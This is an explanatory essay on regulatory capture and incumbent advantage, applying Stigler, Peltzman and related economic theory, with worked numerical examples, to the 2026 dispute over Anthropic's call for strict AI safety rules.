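# Incumbent advantage and regulatory capture in strict rules for new entrants

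## What the charge of incumbent protection says

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay asking Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a government power to block the training or release of new AI models. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules and start-ups cannot.

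The charge is that firms already in a market sometimes gain from strict rules, because the rules keep rivals out or cost them more. Economists have long said this about taxis and trucking. The charge is especially pointed in AI, since several of the companies that warn most loudly about catastrophe are also the furthest ahead. If it is right, a law meant to prevent disaster could mainly protect their lead.

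### Terms

An incumbent is a firm already operating in a market when a legislature or regulator makes a rule. An entrant is a firm that starts competing in that market later, or would have if not for the rule. This definition includes companies that are never founded, since a rule may have its largest effect on them.

A barrier to entry is a cost or prohibition that an entrant faces and the incumbent does not, or did not when it entered. Economists have argued over the definition since the 1950s, and in AI it matters whether the definition counts costs the incumbent did not face when it entered. If it does, a new law requiring every developer to pay for a yearly audit would create a barrier when today's leaders grew large before audits were required.

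Rent is profit above what a firm needs to stay in the market, and the rent at issue here comes from a rule that limits competition. Econlib's *Beware Calls for AI Regulation* applies both ideas to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested at a 2023 hearing that an agency should license large AI models. The article argues that OpenAI could keep its margins either by continually improving ChatGPT or by having the government reduce the number of firms that enter the market.

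Grandfathering exempts existing products, plants or firms from a rule that binds new ones. An AI law that required safety tests only for models released after a certain date would grandfather every model already on sale.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Laws usually identify these companies by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and sometimes also by revenue.

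Risk tolerance is the highest probability or expected amount of harm that a developer or regulator will accept, so a strict limit means a low tolerance. Statutes rarely state it as a number, but a draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in 2026 comes fairly close. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or badly hurting more than 50 people. The bill gives figures for the size of the harm but describes its probability only as "foreseeable" and "imminent".

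Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's interests. Other writers define it more broadly. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), described capture as the process "through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". By that definition, a company that persuades a ministry to adopt an excellent rule has captured the ministry. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on AI risks that its authors consider overlooked, still requires that regulation move away from the public interest, but allows the beneficiary to be any special interest.

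The narrow definition does not require bribery. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture need not be corrupt, and *Law Proofing the Future* describes how it can happen innocently when lawmakers who know that they lack expertise turn to the people who have it, who in AI mostly work for the dominant companies. Capture also does not require strict rules. A captured regulator can be lenient, and that kind of capture may create no barrier to anyone. The standard modern example of capture is the Minerals Management Service, the US offshore drilling regulator at the time of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which let BP and dozens of other companies drill in the Gulf of Mexico without first getting environmental permits that the law required.

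### Two theories of regulation

The public-interest theory of regulation holds that governments regulate to correct market failures. For example, a factory owner does not pay for the smoke that neighbours breathe, and a patient cannot judge a drug before swallowing it. The theory goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou and prevailed in the New Deal era. The economic theory, which George Stigler set out in 1971, treats regulation as something that industries seek and governments supply. A firm with millions at stake will lobby over a rule for years, while a customer who stands to lose three dollars will never read it. If governments regulate to prevent harm, we would expect a rule to apply to everyone who creates the hazard, including existing firms. If industries get the rules they want, we would expect exemptions for existing firms and costs that fall hardest on firms that are too small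 to lobby or do not yet exist. Many statutes fit both descriptions, so the fact that a rule helps incumbents does not show why it exists.

### Four claims inside one charge

Someone who calls an AI safety law "regulatory capture" may be making any of four claims, and often makes all of them at once:

1. Support: incumbents favour the rule.
2. Influence: incumbents shaped the rule.
3. Unequal burden: the rule costs entrants more than it costs incumbents.
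4. Net public harm: the rule leaves the public worse off than it would be without the rule.

Incumbents' support for regulation is the easiest part of the charge to check, because it appears in speeches, testimony and lobbying disclosures. AI executives have voiced plenty of it. VandeHei and Allen reported that on the day of Amodei's essay, Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI systems may become, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a global pact to keep humans in control. But a company's position on a specific bill or rule is better evidence than its general praise for regulation, because it can ask for "rules" and still fight every bill.

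Influence is harder to prove, because it is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. The useful evidence is drafts, meeting records and the history of individual clauses. In *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, repeats the view of its analyst Adam Thierer that AI incumbents often write regulation. From the other side of the argument, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) map industry interference and government complicity in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word, since "Big Business has custody, as the father of the regulations".

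An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the company's draft bill, which is about as direct as proof of attempted authorship gets. But Bot Mutiny notes that the draft's language mirrors California's AI laws. If Congress later passed similar wording, the match alone would not show whether Congress had taken it from Anthropic or from California.

Testing whether a rule burdens some firms more than others requires figures on compliance costs per unit of output for firms of different sizes and ages, and on rates of entry before and after the rule. The burden also depends heavily on which firms the rule covers. Sacks objected that Amodei's plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. This objection mostly doesn't apply to a law that binds only frontier developers, because a firm that adapts a small model would have no direct compliance costs. However, some AI safety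 advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and modify, and the objection would apply to a law that addressed that worry.

Net public harm requires the most evidence to show. An analyst has to weigh the harm a rule prevents against higher prices, missing products and slower innovation, then compare the net result with that of a realistic alternative. For rules aimed at catastrophic AI risk, the main benefit is a lower chance of an event that has not happened, so no one can measure that benefit directly from past data.

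Writers often move from the claim that a rule favors incumbents to the claim that it leaves the public worse off. Another paper from the R Street Institute uses the "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory, about coalitions between people who want a rule on moral grounds and people who profit from it. It argues that such coalitions can produce AI rules that disproportionately advantage incumbents, "with all the same concomitant costs to consumers, growth, and innovation" as direct lobbying. The paper may be right about the costs, but showing that the public is worse off also requires an estimate of what the rules prevent.

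A hypothetical example helps distinguish the claims. A ferry company called Northline carries 100,000 passengers a year across a lake, and a new company, Skiff, plans to start with 5,000.

An incumbent can support a rule without having influenced it. Suppose a ferry sinks abroad and parliament copies an international safety code word for word. Northline applauds the decision but played no part in it.

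An incumbent can influence a rule without burdening entrants more than itself. Northline's lawyers draft a rule that requires a $40 life jacket for every seat, because an accident on anyone's boat would scare away Northline's passengers too. Parliament adopts the draft, and Skiff pays as much per seat as Northline does.

A rule can burden operators unequally without harming the public on balance. Parliament makes every operator pay $50,000 a year for an inspection, which comes to 50 cents a passenger for Northline and $10 a passenger for Skiff, which gives up. Northline, which had been just breaking even, raises its fare by $1 and collects another $100,000 a year. Half of that pays for the inspection and half is rent. Passengers have lost $100,000 and the chance of a rival boat, but they are still better off if the inspections save an average of one life a year.

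If Northline's boats were sound all along and the inspections save nobody, the same rule does net harm. The prices, the rent and Skiff's withdrawal are the same in both versions, so an observer can't use them to tell which version is true. The burden on Skiff also doesn't show that Northline influenced the rule, because bereaved families might have won it over Northline's objections, and Skiff would still have given up.

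Amodei's essay shows that he supports new rules and has tried to influence policy in Washington. Sacks's remark about fixed costs is only a forecast that such rules would burden some companies more than others, because VandeHei and Allen could find no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject.

Motive is a separate question from all four. Sacks had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still objects that Amodei's company is winning the race it proposes to slow. This seems the better way to argue, because an executive's sincerity doesn't determine whether a rule is good or whether it happens to suit the company.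 One can also worry about influence without opposing regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls President Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Two lines between old and new

"Incumbent" is a relative word, and arguments about AI use it along two different lines.

The incumbents can be older industries, with AI as the new entrant. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists groups whose economic interests AI threatens, among them schools and universities, health care, finance, lawyers and media companies. A rule that only a licensed lawyer may give legal advice protects lawyers from AI, whatever else it does. The incumbents can also be today's leading AI developers, with later developers as the entrants. A rule that every new model must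 pass a $20 million evaluation might protect OpenAI from a company founded next year.

A leading AI developer is a newcomer when it competes with older industries and an incumbent when it competes with later AI developers. Evidence that rules protect incumbents in one of these contests is therefore weak evidence that they do so in the other. For example, proof that hospitals lobbied for tight limits on AI diagnosis would not show that Anthropic or Google gains from those limits, and might suggest that they lose.

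A strict rule can also shrink AI's share of a market while raising the leading developer's share of the AI work. Suppose that without the rule, AI would do 40% of a country's legal work and the leading developer would have half of that, or 20% of all legal work. The rule cuts AI's share to 30%. If it also drives out enough rivals to raise the leader's share of AI work to four-fifths, the leader ends up with 24% of all legal work and gains from the rule. If the leader's share of AI work rises only to three-fifths, it ends up with 18% and loses. The claim that a leading developer profits from strictness therefore requires estimates of both how much the rule shrinks AI as a whole and how much it reduces competition among developers, but people who make the charge usually mention only the competition.

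### Why the charge matters for strict limits on AI risk

The case for a very low risk tolerance rests partly on trust. Few voters or legislators can judge how likely an AI catastrophe is, so they rely on people who can, many of whom work at the leading developers. When these people ask for strict limits on their own products, the request looks like evidence that the danger is real. According to the charge of incumbent protection, they might instead be asking because strict rules keep out new competitors. If strictness toward new things comes from incumbents' interests, there is less reason to believe that it protects the public.

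How much self-interest weakens a developer's warning as evidence depends on how the developer would have behaved if the danger were small. Suppose a leading developer would call for a strict limit with probability 0.8 if the risk were high and 0.2 if it were low. Hearing the call should then multiply a listener's odds that the risk is high by four. If a rent from the limit raises the second probability to 0.6, the multiplier drops to about 1.3. If the developer would be equally likely to make the call either way, the multiplier is one and the call provides no evidence. The charge gives no reason to put the multiplier below one, so a self-interested warning does not make the danger less likely. Evidence that never depended on the developer's word, such as outside tests of a model, keeps its full weight.

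Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks, VandeHei and Allen reported. Rent-seeking explains this voluntary delay less well than it explains essays or a call for legislation, because the delay puts no burden on rivals and, if anything, gives them time. The delay is still imperfect evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and a reputation for caution may be valuable to it.

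*Law Proofing the Future* warns that legislators who hurry to protect the public from a technological threat may expose it to regulatory capture, which the paper describes as a subtler and more enduring danger. It cites three features that make AI especially prone to capture: rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the industry does, and resources concentrated in a few firms. None of these features implies that the resulting rules will be too strict. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that AI safety advocates reacted angrily to Anthropic's draft bill in October 2026 because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company said it would revise the text. They objected that an incumbent had asked for too high a risk tolerance. A legislator who discounts strict proposals because incumbents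 might profit from them has the same reason to discount lenient ones.

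## Why established firms seek control over entry

In his 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler asked what industries want from the state and why they so often get it. The state can offer its power to coerce, and industries give political parties votes and money in exchange for its use. He concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

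### What an industry can ask for

Stigler listed four benefits that a state can give an industry. One is cash. By 1968, US airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies, which they could collect even if they carried no mail. Another is control over the entry of new rivals. An industry can also ask the state to hold back substitutes and promote complements. Butter producers, for example, want less margarine and more bread. Finally, an industry can ask for price-fixing, which is most useful to firms too numerous to keep to a private agreement.

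Stigler argued that powerful industries don't usually seek cash subsidies because new firms would enter to claim a share, though he thought an industry that can't easily expand would prefer the money. He used quotas on imported oil as an example. They cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, and he supposed that the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion from the Treasury. But refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm that opened a refinery to claim it, while quotas let the existing refiners keep more of the gain.

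Rasmusen and Zupan (1991), in *Extending the economic theory of regulation to the form of policy*, use a numerical example to show why an incumbent may prefer a ban on entry to a subsidy or a price floor. A single firm makes a product for $2 a unit and faces a demand of price = 10 − 2 × quantity. It sells 2 units at $6 each and earns $8. Ten rivals with the same costs then enter. If the government does nothing, competition pushes the price down to $2 and the incumbent earns nothing. A subsidy of $1 a unit doesn't help the incumbent, because the eleven firms bid the price down to $1 and customers get the whole subsidy. If the government forbids prices below $6, total profit stays at $8, but the eleven firms split it, leaving the incumbent about 70 cents. If the government bans entry, the incumbent keeps the full $8.

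An outright ban isn't even necessary in this model. Any fixed fee that only newcomers pay will keep them out, however small, because they expect price competition to leave them nothing with which to pay it. That result depends on constant costs and all-out price competition, so nobody should apply it directly to a real industry. Entry barriers also suit politicians, Rasmusen and Zupan argue. They need no new taxes, and they leave nobody worse off than before, since customers only miss a price cut that they have never had. (Customers would have gained $12 from open competition, which is more than the $8 the incumbent keeps.)

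However, a firm may have little to fear from entry if it has sunk very large costs or if each extra unit costs it less than the last. It would then prefer subsidies or government orders to control over entry. An AI developer that was sure nobody could catch up would have little use for an entry barrier.

Stigler thought that official control over entry was vastly more effective than anything firms could do for themselves, such as holding prices low to discourage newcomers. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since Congress created it in 1938. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation decides which new banks get deposit insurance, and had used that power to reduce the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60 percent. These figures are good evidence that agencies kept firms out, but weaker evidence that existing airlines and banks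 had arranged it, which Stigler largely inferred from their gains.

His general hypothesis was that every industry with enough political power to use the state will seek to control entry. Without a separate measure of "enough" power, the hypothesis is hard to refute, because one can always say that an industry with no entry barrier was too weak to get one.

### Why small groups outbid voters

Most voters lose from an oil import quota, and Stigler was confident that they would reject one in a direct and informed vote. He began his explanation of why they never get that vote by contrasting voting with shopping. A company that ships a lot of freight in effect votes for rail or road every day, in proportion to how much it ships. In politics everybody votes at once, every few years, for a representative who will decide hundreds of questions, and people with no interest in freight have the same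 vote as the shipper. The quota's annual cost of $5 billion came to roughly $25 for each American, and few people would spend an evening on oil policy to save part of that.

The industry has every reason to put time into politics. It can offer a party campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers, and it can pay to persuade other voters, or at least to keep them quiet. A representative who refuses ten large industries makes ten opponents who will work to elect a more obliging successor. The people who benefit from those refusals are scattered, and most don't know they have benefited. Stigler argued that nobody can hold office on the combined support of everyone who opposes oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards.

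Lobbying creates a free-rider problem among firms, since a firm that leaves the lobbying to others still benefits from the result. A few large firms can solve this problem more easily than thousands of small ones, so one might expect concentrated industries to lobby more. Stigler called this only a plausible conjecture.

Stigler also didn't think that a captured regime would necessarily favour the largest firms. Small firms have votes and local representatives, and they have more political influence than their share of output would give them. When the government first handed out oil import quotas, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil input, while the largest got 3.8 percent.

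### Railroads and the weight of trucks

Stigler's main statistical evidence came from state limits on trucks, which were a new competitor to railroads. Trucks hardly travelled between cities before 1925. By 1930 they carried an estimated 4 percent of intercity freight, and railroads had noticed the competition. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Stigler reasoned that if these limits reflected economic interests, states would be more lenient where many farmers owned trucks and where railroads carried freight over long distances, since trucks competed well only on short hauls. He also expected states with better roads to allow heavier trucks, because the public would worry less about damage.

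For four-wheel trucks in 48 states, his estimate was:

weight limit = 12.28 + 0.0336 × farm trucks + 0.0287 × rail haul + 0.2641 × good roads

The limit is in thousands of pounds. "Farm trucks" means trucks per 1,000 farm workers, "rail haul" is the average length of a rail shipment in miles, and "good roads" is the percentage of highways with a high-quality surface. An extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. The formula gives about 30,100 pounds for New York, where the actual limit was 33,600, and about 20,000 for Kentucky, where the actual limit was 18,000.

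The three variables account for about half of the variation between states in the four-wheel limits (R² = 0.50). They account for only a quarter of the variation in the limits for six-wheel trucks (R² = 0.24), which one might expect to worry railroads more, and the six-wheel estimate for road quality is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. New York had the highest four-wheel limit of any state, even though its rail hauls were among the shortest in the country and its railroads should therefore have had much to fear from trucks. In the regression, the state's many farm trucks and good roads outweigh the effect of its short rail hauls.

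A more serious problem is that the same pattern could arise without any lobbying. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* repeats an objection from *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss 2014). Sparsely populated states need long rail hauls to reach their people, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. Legislatures that cared only about safety might therefore set higher weight limits in exactly the states where Stigler expected them. His second test, on when states began to license barbers, dentists and other occupations, was weaker still, and he said that its results were not robust.

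The better evidence of railroad influence may be the truck weight laws in Texas and Louisiana. Both states let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad between them. It is hard to see how safety or road damage could justify the difference.

The weight limits applied to old and new truckers alike, so they protected railroads but not established truckers. Established truckers later gained protection from new competitors when the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) began licensing interstate carriers. The number of these carriers in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 16,003 in 1967, although trucks were carrying far more freight and applicants were asking for more than 5,000 new certificates a year by the end of that period.

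### Why polluters may prefer a quota to a tax

Economists usually recommend taxing pollution, but governments usually limit it directly. In 1975 James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, two founders of public choice theory (the economic study of politics), proposed that governments choose limits partly because polluters prefer them to taxes. Keohane, Revesz and Stavins restate their model in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*. In the model, firms can pollute less only by producing less.

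Suppose that 100 identical firms each make 10 units at a cost of $10 a unit, and that the price in dollars is 20 − total quantity/100. Together they make 1,000 units, the price is $10, and every firm just breaks even. The government then limits each firm to 8 units and bars new firms from entering. Output falls to 800 units and the price rises to $12. Unit costs rise to $10.50 because plants now run below their most efficient output, but each firm earns $1.50 a unit, or $12 in total. The limit raises profits by restricting output, as a cartel would, so the firms could reasonably prefer it to no regulation.

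If new firms may enter under the same 8-unit limit, they will keep entering as long as the price exceeds $10.50. The 118th firm brings output to 944 units and the price to $10.56, which leaves each firm 48 cents of profit. With a 119th, every firm would make a small loss.

A tax of $2 a unit works differently. If all 100 firms went on making 10 units each, the price would stay at $10 and each firm would lose $20. So firms cut back and some close, until 80 remain, each making 10 units and selling them at $12. They pay $2 of that in tax, and the remaining $10 just covers their costs.

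| Policy | Firms | Total output | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 1,000 | $10.00 | $0 |
| 8-unit quota, entry barred | 100 | 800 | $12.00 | $12.00 |
| 8-unit quota, open entry | 118 | 944 | $10.56 | $0.48 |
| $2 tax, long run | 80 | 800 | $12.00 | $0 |

The tax and the closed quota cut output by the same amount and cost customers the same. The tax raises $1,600 for the government. Under the quota, firms keep $1,200 of that sum as profit, and the other $400 covers the extra cost of running every plant below its most efficient size.

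If new firms can enter freely, the quota also fails as environmental policy, because output and pollution fall by less than 6 percent instead of 20. An official who cares only about clean air therefore has a reason to bar new firms, which is also what the established polluters want.

Economists soon published corrections. Gary Yohe objected in 1976 that the comparison was unfair, since the tax makes firms pay for the right to pollute and the quota gives it to them free. An equivalent quota would charge for it. In the example, the government could auction permits for 800 units, firms would bid $2 for each, and they would again end up with no profit. Neither firms nor economists would then have a reason to prefer one policy over the other. Yohe's objection seems right, but incumbents still gain when governments hand out quotas free, so the political argument holds in a narrower form.

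Rules that benefit established firms need not be fixed limits. If the government gave each of the 100 firms 8 permits that it could sell, each permit would be worth $2 and each firm would be $16 better off, compared with $12 under a fixed quota. Newcomers would have to buy their permits, so the government would not need a law to keep them out. Keohane and colleagues admit that the theory does not explain why US environmental law relied so heavily on fixed standards when free permits would also have enriched existing firms.

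Main and Baird (1976), in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, corrected a different part of the original article, about two consumers whose consumption harms each other. Buchanan and Tullock had argued that one of the two might prefer equal quotas to a tax. Main and Baird showed that both would prefer the tax if the government returned the revenue in equal shares. Under equal quotas, the keener consumer would buy part of the other's allowance, and after trading both would consume exactly what they would have under the tax. Someone who preferred the quota wouldn't pay to get away from it. The proof assumes that people value the returned revenue at its full amount. Main and Baird suspected that they don't, which might explain why equal limits are popular. The correction doesn't affect the case of the 100 firms.

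Real firms can also fit filters or change their materials. Standards may still raise profits when firms have these options, but only under particular conditions, and the evidence that they do is thin. Keohane and colleagues describe one study in which cotton producers' share prices rose on news of a US limit on workplace cotton dust, and a later, more comprehensive study that reached the opposite conclusion.

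In 1986 the US government proposed to let airlines keep and trade the take-off and landing slots they held at four busy airports, where it had restricted peak-hour flights since 1968. At the congressional hearings, the large airlines, which held most of the slots, supported the proposal. Smaller airlines that wanted to expand, such as People Express, called for an auction or lottery of many of the slots. This is a single case, but it shows what firms asked for, which most studies in this field only infer from who profited.

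### Why industry rarely gets everything

In Stigler's auction the highest bidder wins control of the regulation. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, asked how much the winner would get, and found that it would be less than a private cartel would deliver. His regulator wants votes. A higher price wins votes from producers, because it raises their profits, and loses votes among consumers. The regulator keeps raising the price until the two effects balance:

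votes per dollar of profit × extra profit from a $1 price rise = votes lost to a $1 price rise

As long as consumers punish higher prices at all, the right-hand side is positive. The extra profit from a higher price must then be positive too, so the regulator stops raising the price while a further increase would still add to profits.

The pollution example shows why a politician has little reason to let the price rise all the way to the level a cartel would choose. Suppose unit costs stay at $10 and no new firms can enter. A cartel would then charge $15, sell 500 units and earn $2,500. Raising the price from $14 to $15 adds only $100 to its profits but costs customers $550. A politician who gave a dollar of profit twice the weight of a dollar of customers' money would set the price at $13.33.

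Peltzman drew further conclusions from this, offering some as working hypotheses. Regulators have most to gain in markets where the price starts out fully competitive or fully monopolised, which might explain why governments came to regulate both taxis and telephone companies. Growing demand and falling costs make an industry more attractive to regulate, because there is more to hand out. He expected regulators to favour producers in depressions and consumers in booms. Regulators can also treat members of the same group differently, giving some consumers a subsidised price and making some producers pay for it.

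Peltzman's revision makes the theory more believable but harder to test, because it is consistent with nearly any price between the competitive and cartel levels and sets aside the question of who gets what share. Under the revised theory, an industry may have helped shape a law even if the law includes a few consumer-friendly clauses.

### Deregulation

Within a few years of Stigler's article, the United States began to dismantle much of the regulation he had described. Rasmusen and Zupan note that the Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines out until 1977. Congress then opened the industry and eventually abolished the board. In *The mismanagement of air transport*, Kroszner and Hahn (1989) thought the savings from airline deregulation might exceed $15 billion a year. Cary Coglianese, writing in the Stigler Center's ProMarket, finds it "far from clear" how a theory that incumbents use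 rules to restrict entry can also explain the repeal of those rules.

In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), Peltzman describes how the first attempt to reform trucking failed. In 1971 he sat on a White House committee that wanted more competition in trucking and rail. Truckers and their union lobbied hard against the plan, while the railroads and shippers who stood to gain did very little. Then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives called a meeting and explained that most of the 435 members had truckers and a union branch in their districts. That ended the plan, as Stigler would have expected.

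The Republican leader was Gerald Ford. As president in 1975, he told his economic advisers to make transport deregulation their highest priority. Within five years Congress had enacted everything on the 1971 committee's list. Peltzman argues that the old arrangement had become too expensive. Inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and the government was losing billions on a bankrupt railroad it had taken over.

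This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the event. It is also hard to reconcile with his own expectation that regulators favour producers in bad times, since consumers won in the late 1970s, when times were bad. The railroads' defeat is easier to explain, because regulation no longer earned them any rent and they had little left to defend. The truckers were still earning rents, and they were organised and fought reform, yet they lost to a dispersed public that had barely lobbied. Noll, in *The Economics and Politics of the Slowdown in Regulatory Reform*, attributes the reforms of the period in large measure to economic policy research, which has no obvious role in a theory based on votes and money.

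But the airlines' protection lasted almost forty years. Stigler's theory seems quite good at explaining why barriers persist but bad at predicting when they will fall.

### Industries that fight new rules

Industries often oppose regulation, which they should welcome if Stigler is right that they acquire it. Peltzman, in the same collection, says that industry "perhaps mainly" resists new regulation, and cites the consumer laws of the early twentieth century, the labour laws of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s. Cass Sunstein, who oversaw US federal rulemaking from 2009 to 2012, calls Stigler's "as a rule" claim false. One of his examples is a 2014 requirement for rear-view cameras in new cars, which car companies strenuously opposed and the government expected to cost more than $600 million a year. Neither Sunstein's examples, a handful of rules he remembers and approved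 of, nor Stigler's example of truck limits can establish what happens as a rule.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, another contributor to Lancieri and colleagues, describes a case that is more awkward for both sides. The US drug laws of 1938 and 1962 raised the cost of entering the industry, yet the established companies that stood to gain most "fought these laws tooth and nail". Their opposition is strong evidence against the claims that incumbents supported or procured the laws, but not against the claim that the laws burdened entrants more. Stigler later advised economists to deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual effects, which in this case would have led them to conclude wrongly that the incumbents were behind the laws.

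A firm may oppose a rule that could protect it because it does not know whether it will gain. Keohane and colleagues cite a study of a water pollution bill in which legislators with a paper producer in their district voted against it whether or not that producer stood to gain on its competitors. The costs of a rule are certain and arrive early, while the benefit depends on details that an agency will settle later. Peltzman adds that companies and their lobbyists have spent years learning to work within the existing arrangements, and new ones make that knowledge worthless.

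Groups other than established firms also demand many rules. Environmental groups such as Greenpeace and the Sierra Club have shaped pollution law, and according to the closing essay of the series, in ProMarket, Peltzman readily admits that Stigler's theory has no role for them. Stigler acknowledged that some regulation is plainly onerous for the industry concerned, but he considered it exceptional.

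Peltzman suggests treating the creation of a regulation and its operation as separate questions. Industry often loses the fight over whether there will be a rule. It then takes a leading part in deciding what the rule says and how the agency applies it, when few others are still paying attention. Susan Dudley, a former head of the office that Sunstein ran, makes a similar point about the carmakers who stood beside President Obama in 2009 to endorse tighter fuel standards. A national standard spared them a patchwork of state rules and may have held off foreign competitors. If this is right, incumbents' interests should be easier to find in the details of a law, such as an exemption for existing plants, than in the fact that it passed.

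## Strict rules for newcomers and exemptions for existing operations

US law often exempts existing facilities and products from new rules. In *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, Stavins (2005) found stricter rules for newcomers in laws on air, water, hazardous waste, workplace safety and car safety, and in building codes. An exempt plant avoids the cost of complying. It may also be able to charge more, because its new competitors must comply.

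### Where the rent comes from

Suppose old and new plants both make a product for $10 a unit, including a normal return on the investment. The government then requires safety equipment that adds $3 a unit, but only at new plants. The price can now rise to $13 before anyone builds a competing plant.

Whether it rises depends on demand. Suppose the old plants can make 1,000 units in total, and customers buy 50 fewer units for every $1 increase in the price.

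| Units customers would buy at $10 | Price | Output of old plants | Output of new plants | Rent per unit at old plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 | 1,000 | 0 | $0 |
| 1,100 | $12 | 1,000 | 0 | $2 |
| 1,200 | $13 | 1,000 | 50 | $3 |
| 1,500 | $13 | 1,000 | 350 | $3 |

The old plants gain nothing on the day the rule takes effect. They start earning rent once demand outgrows their capacity, and that rent rises until it reaches $3 a unit, when new plants become worth building.

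If the old plants had to install the equipment too, the price in the bottom row would still be $13, but the old plants' costs would also be $13 a unit and their gain would disappear. Under either rule, customers pay $4,050 more than they would at $10 a unit. When every plant must comply, all of that money pays for safety equipment for all 1,350 units. With the exemption, $1,050 pays for equipment for 350 units, and the owners of the old plants keep the other $3,000.

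The rent also depends on the old plants not competing it away. If they could add capacity at $10 a unit without losing the exemption, each would want to expand whenever the price was above $10, and the price would fall back. The rent lasts only if the old sites are full, the law treats an expansion as new, or the owners hold back output. This condition is harder to meet when the maker can copy its product cheaply, as with an AI model already on sale.

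Environmental rules generally burden expansions as well as new firms, according to Keohane and colleagues, so a firm with no plans to grow gains the most from them. A firm that wants to grow would prefer a strict rule that existing companies can avoid. The US "bubble" policy on air pollution let a company avoid the strict standard for a new source by cutting emissions at an old source of its own. Newcomers didn't have this option because they had no old sources.

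The exemption also keeps old plants running longer. As a plant ages, its upkeep costs more. If its costs had risen to $12 a unit, it would close and be replaced at a price of $10, but it stays open at a price of $13. This delay can leave pollution higher for a time than it would be without the rule, whether or not anybody lobbied for the rule. Suppose old plants emit 10 kilograms a unit, while new ones would emit 4 without the rule and 2 with it. Without the rule, owners would replace 200 of their 1,000 units of capacity this year, and emissions would fall from 10,000 to 8,800 kilograms. If the rule leads them to postpone half of those replacements, emissions fall only to 9,200. Stavins concludes from the empirical studies that such rules delay replacement and raise the cost of cutting pollution, and that in some cases they have slowed environmental progress.

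### Legislation as a market

Keohane and colleagues explain the pattern by treating Congress as a market in which legislators supply support for a policy and interest groups demand it. Legislators can provide support by voting, drafting, holding hearings and persuading colleagues. In return, groups offer anything that helps a legislator win re-election, such as votes, money, endorsements or volunteers' time. How much a legislator wants in return depends on ideology, opinion in the home district and the time the work takes. The policy that attracts the most total support generally wins.

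On the demand side, existing firms want strict standards for new plants because entry would otherwise erode the rents they earn under regulation. Environmental groups often support these standards as a sign of progress, even if only a symbolic one. Unions may also support them because their members work in existing plants. Consumers end up paying, but their organisations have rarely taken an interest in such details and have tended to side with the environmental groups.

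A legislator who puts most of the cost of a rule on "unbuilt factories" offends few constituents. A strict standard is also easy to announce, and voters are less likely to notice its exemptions.

*The political economy of environmental regulation* (Hahn, 1990) simplifies the bargain to two groups that each rank four options from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| Standard for new plants | Standard for old plants | Industry's ranking | Environmentalists' ranking |
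|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1 | 4 |
| High | Low | 2 | 2 |
| Low | High | 3 | 3 |
| High | High | 4 | 1 |

A legislator who needs the support of both groups will avoid each group's least preferred option. Of the two options that remain, both groups prefer the high standard for new plants. In this model, industry only has to care more about the costs of existing firms than about those of future ones; it doesn't have to want a barrier to entry. A law that protects incumbents could therefore be a compromise, even if they would have preferred no strict standard at all.

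Keohane and colleagues concede that there is no conclusive evidence for their account of what firms demand, and that hardly any study measures how much an industry spent to get a rule.

### Who gains

Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, showed that a standard can raise profits even if existing firms must comply with it. This can happen only if the standard restricts output, as in the pollution quota described earlier, or adds more to the cost of a plant's last units than to its average cost.

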